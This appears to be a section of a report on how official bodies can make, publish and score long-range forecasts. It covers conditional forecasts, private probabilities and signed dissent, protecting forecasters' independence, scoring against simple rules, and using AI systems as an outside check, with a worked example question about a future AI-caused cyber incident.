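In the earlier wind farm example, the baseline assumed the tax credit would expire and projected 60 new farms in ten years, while renewal would bring 100. Suppose analysts see an 80% chance that Congress keeps renewing the credit and a 20% chance that it expires on schedule. Their unconditional forecast is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92 farms. The agency would publish both numbers, since legislators need the 60 to measure a bill's effect and engineers need the 92 to plan a grid.

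For several years around 2010, CBO published an alternative scenario beside its long-term baseline. The alternative assumed that Congress would keep extending expiring tax cuts and cancelling scheduled cuts in doctors' pay. But CBO gave no probability for either path, so readers had to judge for themselves how likely each was.

The drawback is political, because analysts have to guess who will win elections to arrive at 80%, and the losing side will hold that against them. Legislators could also cite the 92 as proof that renewal costs nothing. An agency could avoid some of this by asking an outside panel for the probabilities and continuing to measure bills only against the baseline. Nobody seems to have tested whether users plan better with both numbers.

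The list of assumptions is aimed at assumption drag. Beside each one, the agency writes the date it adopted the assumption and an observation that would make it give the assumption up. Three of the assumptions from earlier sections might have looked like this:

| Assumption | Observation that would retire it |
|---|---|
| Yearly solar installations will level off | Installations exceed the projection several years in a row |
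| American energy use will keep growing | Use is no higher than five years earlier |
| Nobody can contain a new respiratory virus | A country contains one by isolating patients and their contacts |

British planners could not have written down the third row in 2011 without noticing that SARS had already met the condition in 2003.

Choosing the observation is hard because a rule that raises fewer false alarms also takes longer to detect a real change. Suppose an unbiased forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low each year, independently of other years. A rule that retires an assumption after four misses in a row on the same side would have a 77% chance of a false alarm within 20 years. Requiring six in a row reduces this to 24%, but it then takes six years to detect a real change. The IEA's solar projections would have triggered either rule. Six years is far too long for AI, so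 a panel would need monthly or quarterly data and would have to accept more false alarms.

### Private probabilities and signed dissent

To avoid the losses from consensus drafting, an institution can ask each member for a probability before the group discusses the question, ask again in private afterward, and publish both rounds. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites experiments in which people who saw each other's predictions became more alike and their average became less accurate. The first round records what members thought before they could influence each other, and the second lets them use what they learned from the discussion.

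Discussion often doesn't produce agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 tournament partly to find out whether people with opposing views on threats to humanity could persuade each other. After months of debate, with rewards for persuasive arguments, the two sides had hardly moved closer on the risk from AI, so a single figure would have misrepresented both.

An official body can publish the full range of its members' forecasts, as the US Federal Reserve does. Since 2012 it has shown each policymaker's interest rate forecast as an anonymous dot on a chart. Investors sometimes mistake the dots for promises, which has annoyed several policymakers, but the Fed has continued the practice.

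Publishing an average also gives members a reason to exaggerate. In the example of five agencies judging whether a government will collapse, the most worried agency said 60% and the mean was 24%. If that agency had said 100%, the mean would have been 32%. Scoring discourages this, because an agency that really believes 60% expects a Brier score of 0.24 if it says 60% and 0.40 if it says 100% (lower is better). But scoring is a weak deterrent when nobody will compute the score for thirty years. Publishing the median as well helps, because it would have stayed at 15% despite the exaggeration.

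Dissent is more useful when it includes a probability. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, a page from a public forecasting site, shows one forecaster's 39% beside the group's 52% and gives the difference. A member of an official panel could sign a similar comparison and add a paragraph of reasons. But after the dismissals at the National Intelligence Council, few analysts would want their names beside an unwelcome probability. A panel could publish the numbers immediately and the names when its members' terms end, though that may not reassure members who worry about their next job.

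### The intelligence agencies' forecasting competition

The best evidence on collecting numerical forecasts comes from a competition that the US intelligence agencies' research arm ran from 2011 to 2015. Several university teams gave daily probabilities for the same set of about 500 geopolitical questions, such as whether a particular leader would lose office by a certain date. The podcast *Predicting the Future Is Possible. ‘Superforecasters’ Know How* (2021) recounts how Philip Tetlock recruited and trained ordinary citizens for his team, the Good Judgment Project. The team won easily.

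The project randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions, which made it possible to identify the procedures that worked. Less than an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by 6 to 11%. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, reports that teams consistently beat individuals. Giving more weight to forecasters with better records and making the average forecast more extreme improved accuracy further.

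This is much stronger evidence than most evidence on official foresight, but nearly all the questions closed within a year. The training also taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, the habit that may have made the superforecasters' AI estimates too low. A panel that copied the training unchanged could have more status-quo bias as a result.

The agencies did not adopt the method widely. Their internal prediction market closed in 2020, and Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz (2022) put much of the blame on bureaucratic obstacles. Analysts had little reason to spend time on forecasts that nobody had asked for, and policymakers were used to reading prose. Crowd forecasts probably need people who want to use them as well as a good method. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* finds that markets for monitoring risks, such as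 a military strike or a bank failure, best match people willing to bet with people who want to know the answer.

### Protecting the authors

Britain protects the OBR with several of the usual safeguards. Members of its committee serve five-year terms, and the finance minister can appoint or dismiss them only with a parliamentary committee's consent. With each of its main forecasts, the OBR publishes a log of its substantive contacts with ministers and their advisers. The IPCC formally discloses more, publishing every review comment with the scientists' reply. Reviewers made more than 78,000 comments on the first part of its latest assessment.

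A log of reviewers' questions should include those that led to no change. The finance ministry in the earlier example sent back every growth forecast of 1% and none of 3%. A list of altered numbers might look like ordinary corrections, but a list of all the ministry's questions would show that it had never challenged a high forecast. A log also has drawbacks. Reviewers could avoid it by asking their questions over the phone, and they may keep useful criticism to themselves if they expect newspapers to report it.

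Fixed release dates stop an official from delaying a report until after an election, but they can also require an agency to publish figures that are already wrong, as CBO did after the Supreme Court's tariff ruling. They also protect a report's publication more than its content. The annual threat assessment, which Congress requires, was still published when Global Trends was not, but it no longer had a section on climate change.

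Having several funders limits the damage when one leaves. If four governments pay equal shares and one withdraws, the others each have to pay a third more to maintain the budget. With only two governments, the remaining one has to pay twice as much. But several funders are hardly better than one if they all hold the same view of AI, and each extra funder adds its own reporting requirements and conditions.

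Evidence that independence improves forecasts comes mostly from public finance. Since 2013, euro area governments have had to base their budgets on economic forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed. Jeffrey Frankel and Jesse Schreger (2013) found less over-optimism among governments with an independent fiscal institution that provided budget forecasts. Roel Beetsma and colleagues (2019) likewise associated fiscal councils with more accurate and less optimistic forecasts. But governments that set up a council may already have been more honest. Rossana Merola and Javier Pérez (2013) found that international agencies' forecasts had some of the same faults as governments' own, perhaps because the agencies rely on what governments tell them.

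A government can also undo the protection. Hungary created a fiscal council in 2009, but after the council criticised the budget in 2010, a new government took away its staff and most of its functions.

Chile provides the only test with a time horizon close to that of official foresight. Copper pays for a large part of the Chilean budget, so the finance ministry asks a panel of experts what the price will average over the next ten years. It drops the highest and lowest answers, averages the rest and uses the result to work out how much the government can safely spend. During the boom of the mid-2000s, this kept politicians from treating a high price as permanent. The government saved the extra revenue and spent part of it in the recession of 2009.

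The panel's forecast was still poor, however. For the 2006 budget it expected copper to average 99 US cents a pound, but the price averaged about $3 over the next ten years. The experts had assumed that the price would return to its level before China began to buy so much. Making the panel independent removed the political optimism but not the status-quo bias. Chile was lucky that the remaining error encouraged saving. A country that made the same mistake about the price of something it had to import would have been unprepared.

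### Scoring against simple rules

CBO and the OBR both publish their forecast errors. CBO compares its two-year and five-year economic forecasts with those of the White House and private forecasters, and when it evaluates its budget projections, it removes the effects of laws Congress passed later. The OBR must by law assess its accuracy at least once a year. It divides each budget error into the part due to new policy and the part due to its own forecasting, and keeps a public database of past forecasts. Neither agency can yet score its longest projections this way.

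Comparing an agency's forecasts with those of other professionals is useful but cannot reveal an error that everyone shares. If the agency and a hundred banks all miss a boom, the agency looks average. Comparing its forecasts with a no-change forecast or a trend extrapolation avoids this problem because neither depends on forecasters' opinions. Both also take almost no work to compute.

An agency has to choose the measure of error in advance, because the choice can decide the winner. Take three possible forecasts from 2009 of solar capacity in 2023, which turned out to be 1,419 gigawatts:

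| Forecast for 2023 | Gigawatts | Error in gigawatts | Wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 23 | 1,396 | 62 |
| IEA, interpolated | about 170 | 1,249 | 8 |
| Growth stays at 45% a year | about 4,180 | 2,761 | 3 |

The IEA had the smallest error in gigawatts and the trend had the largest, but the trend had by far the smallest proportional error. Proportional errors make more sense for things that grow exponentially, as many measures of AI do, because absolute errors make any forecast that overshoots look terrible.

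Publishing scores does not force anyone to act on them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the OBR kept expecting British productivity growth to return close to its old rate, and reported every year that this had not happened. It made its first large cut to the assumption in 2017 and reduced it again in 2025. The OBR had the feedback it needed, but no rule for how many misses should lead it to revise the assumption. This is a reason to combine the scores with a list of assumptions and the observations that would lead forecasters to drop them.

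Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and colleagues studied how good forecasts can be when people do get feedback, and published the results in PNAS in October 2026. They used about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, four sites where people bet on events or forecast them. The questions covered twelve subjects and time spans from hours to years, according to the abstract of the preprint, *The knowability of the future*. Overall, events that the crowd gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. This did not surprise the economist Alex Tabarrok, who quotes the final abstract in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026).

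The same abstract mentions over- and underestimation in "highly consequential areas". According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language report on the study, the crowds overestimated the chance of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chance of events connected with elections.

If "yes" usually means that something new happens, these crowds expected too much change in war and technology, the opposite of the bias attributed to official forecasts. People tend to ask about a war when it is in the news, and most such scares pass. Lowering every technology forecast would still be unwise, because the experts and superforecasters in the previous sections greatly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and a correction based on this study would have made their forecasts worse. An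 agency needs a record of resolved questions like its own, and no large record exists for questions about 2050.

### AI systems as an outside check

Until recently, a second opinion from skilled forecasters cost thousands of dollars and took weeks. AI systems can now provide one in minutes. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with a company that makes such systems, estimates in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

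They are also about as accurate as skilled people on short-range questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish several systems from superforecasters on its benchmark. In a separate Metaculus contest between its professional forecasters and AI, the professionals led by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 0.26 points in summer 2026, a gap that could easily be due to chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

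Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects that the benchmark compares new systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024, mostly working alone. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the comparison is old. Good Judgment also objects that a system could do well by copying the market prices supplied with some questions, which matters more for official use. One earlier model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that 442 of the benchmark's 527 entrants scored worse than the price they were given, and that none clearly beat it. Some evidence suggests that the better systems add information that prices lack. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was less accurate than market prices, but combining its forecasts with the prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. Questions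 about 2045 usually have no market price, and nobody knows how well these systems forecast without one.

AI forecasters do not seem to have the same bias as official ones. Spiro tested three older models on 568 resolved questions and found that they overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that 14 of 16 models leaned towards good outcomes, while two of Anthropic's leaned towards bad ones. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) notes that studies conflict on whether models prefer the status quo when they have to choose between options. Statisticians can correct a consistent bias once they have measured it, so it is not a serious problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that such a correction improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

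A worse problem appears when growth is exponential and may suddenly stop. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) gave about 30 models the rising part of a simulated epidemic, as plain numbers, and asked for a range of later values. In each simulation, a public health measure then made cases fall. More capable models tended to forecast worse, because they recognised the exponential trend and raised the top of their range to follow it. They did better than less capable models when growth was linear and ended in the same kind of crash. The same pattern appeared in real data on measles, American house prices and hyperinflation.

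The output of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, included the possibility that a currency reform could end the Brazilian hyperinflation of the 1980s, but its central forecasts still followed the trend and were about seven million times too high. Telling models what the numbers represented corrected the problem for Covid-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation.

This failure is nearly the reverse of the IEA's with solar power. An AI forecaster could therefore be a good check on an agency that always expects growth to level off, because the two are unlikely to be wrong in the same way, but it would be a poor check on a company that expects its own growth to continue. This is a particular worry for forecasts of AI progress, since computing power, revenue and the length of tasks have all grown exponentially and could slow down. Merrill and colleagues also found that yes-or-no scoring hid the failure,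 and that more capable models could even score better on it. An agency that uses AI forecasters should ask them for ranges as well as probabilities.

Asking several AI systems adds little information. The errors of Spiro's three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in a crowd. By the formula used earlier for correlated events, three such models are equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2 independent ones. An agency should therefore give them one line in the published table rather than count them as three separate forecasts. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, is a good example. It shows the experts' medians, the same medians corrected for the experts' past pessimism, and the AI forecasts side by side, with each system's reasons.

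### One AI question from start to finish

The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in gave no probability of serious harm. To estimate one, a panel could first ask, "Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, will an AI system enter a computer network without permission, when no person told it to, and cause at least $1 billion of damage?"

Most of the work is in defining terms precisely enough that the forecast can be scored. Open Philanthropy looked at old long-range forecasts and found many that nobody could score, such as a prediction from 1964 that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use by 1988. Here the panel has to define damage (for example, as repairs and lost business, in 2026 dollars) and name three judges who will decide unclear cases by majority. It must also specify that the judges will estimate the damage if the company involved releases no figures, because throwing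 out such cases would remove some of the worst incidents from the record.

The remaining numbers are invented. Seven members answer privately and say 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 25 and 45%. They discuss the question for a day and answer again:

| Published item | Content |
|---|---|
| Private forecasts before discussion | 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 25, 45% |
| Private forecasts after discussion | 3, 4, 6, 9, 12, 24, 40% |
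| Mean and median after discussion | 14% and 9% |
| If a major government requires containment tests by 2028 | 8% |
| If none does | 20% |
| AI forecasters, as one line | 7% |
| Signed dissent | 40%, with reasons |

The members think there is an even chance that some government will require the tests, so the two conditional forecasts average 14%, the same as the mean. These figures don't establish that a testing law would cut the risk from 20% to 8%, though a minister might conclude that it would. Governments are more likely to pass such a law after a frightening incident or if companies are already cooperating, and either could change the risk independently of the law. Conditional questions are also hard to score, because only one of the two conditions can occur. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasting first among the things AI forecasters still have to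 prove they can do.

The mean and median can lead to opposite decisions, as they did for the five agencies. The panel should announce beforehand which figure it will put in its summary, or members will be tempted to choose the one whose implications they like.

The dissenter writes that hundreds of agents have already cooperated in an attack and that defences are improving more slowly. She adds that she would lower her probability to below 15% if no such incident had caused $10 million of damage by the end of 2028. Readers can check that condition in two years rather than five.

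If nothing of the kind has happened by the end of 2031, the dissenter's Brier score will be 0.16 and the most relaxed member's will be 0.0009. That gap is not enough reason to dismiss her. For a reader who considered the two equally credible at the start, five quiet years should raise the probability that the relaxed member is the better forecaster only from 50% to 62% (0.97 ÷ (0.97 + 0.60)). An incident would instead reduce it to 7%. The panel therefore needs many questions, including smaller versions of this one with thresholds of $10 million and $100 million, which will produce more events and sooner. A forecaster who always says that nothing new will happen should be scored on the same questions.

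All this takes a panel several days per question, most of them spent on definitions. The panel could perhaps do 20 or 30 questions a year, a small share of what a report on AI covers. Members would have to choose those questions before they knew which would make them look good.

### What scoring cannot reach

Small incidents are only a rough guide to catastrophes, which may have different causes, but scoring the catastrophe forecasts would take far too long. If the superforecasters who gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and the experts who gave 12% both thought the risk was spread evenly over the period, reaching 2050 without a catastrophe would shift the odds in the superforecasters' favour by only about 4%. The same outcome would be more informative if the experts had placed most of the risk before 2050, so forecasters should be asked when they expect a catastrophe as well as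 whether they expect one.

Ezra Karger and colleagues (2021) proposed reciprocal scoring as a substitute, which rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to think hard about questions that nobody can settle. In an experiment on short-run questions, it worked about as well as ordinary scoring. But it could worsen status-quo bias. Ben, the analyst in the herding example, kept his warning to himself because his reputation depended on agreeing with Anna, and reciprocal scoring would also reward him for agreeing with her.

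Forecasts that change behaviour are a separate problem. Zerahia (2026), in *Prediction markets and AI are creating a new loophole in election polling*, reports a warning that betting sites can influence election campaigns while avoiding the transparency rules for polls. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Polymarket and Synthetic Simulations* argues for extending those rules to such forecasts. Disclosure helps voters judge a forecast but does not make it easier to score. A panel that warns of an AI incident can record in advance what it expects if nobody responds, and afterwards list the companies that responded. An evaluator still has to guess what would have happened without those responses, and the panel will naturally prefer a guess that makes it look good.

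Long-range forecasts can be scored, although it can take decades. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than other experts did, but they were no better at predicting changes to national borders. Scoring was possible because the experts had given probabilities for clearly defined events and Tetlock had kept their answers for a quarter of a century. The study did not test whether private forecasts or signed dissent would have improved accuracy.

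Few institutions can rely on one researcher to wait until their long-range forecasts can be scored. The team behind Global Trends lasted less than thirty years, and the draft of its last edition is still secret. A panel can reduce the risk that its forecasts are never scored by depositing its questions, probabilities and scoring rules with a university or national archive on the day it publishes, and by paying in advance for someone to score them. This costs little, but the money has to come from a budget that would otherwise fund a new report.
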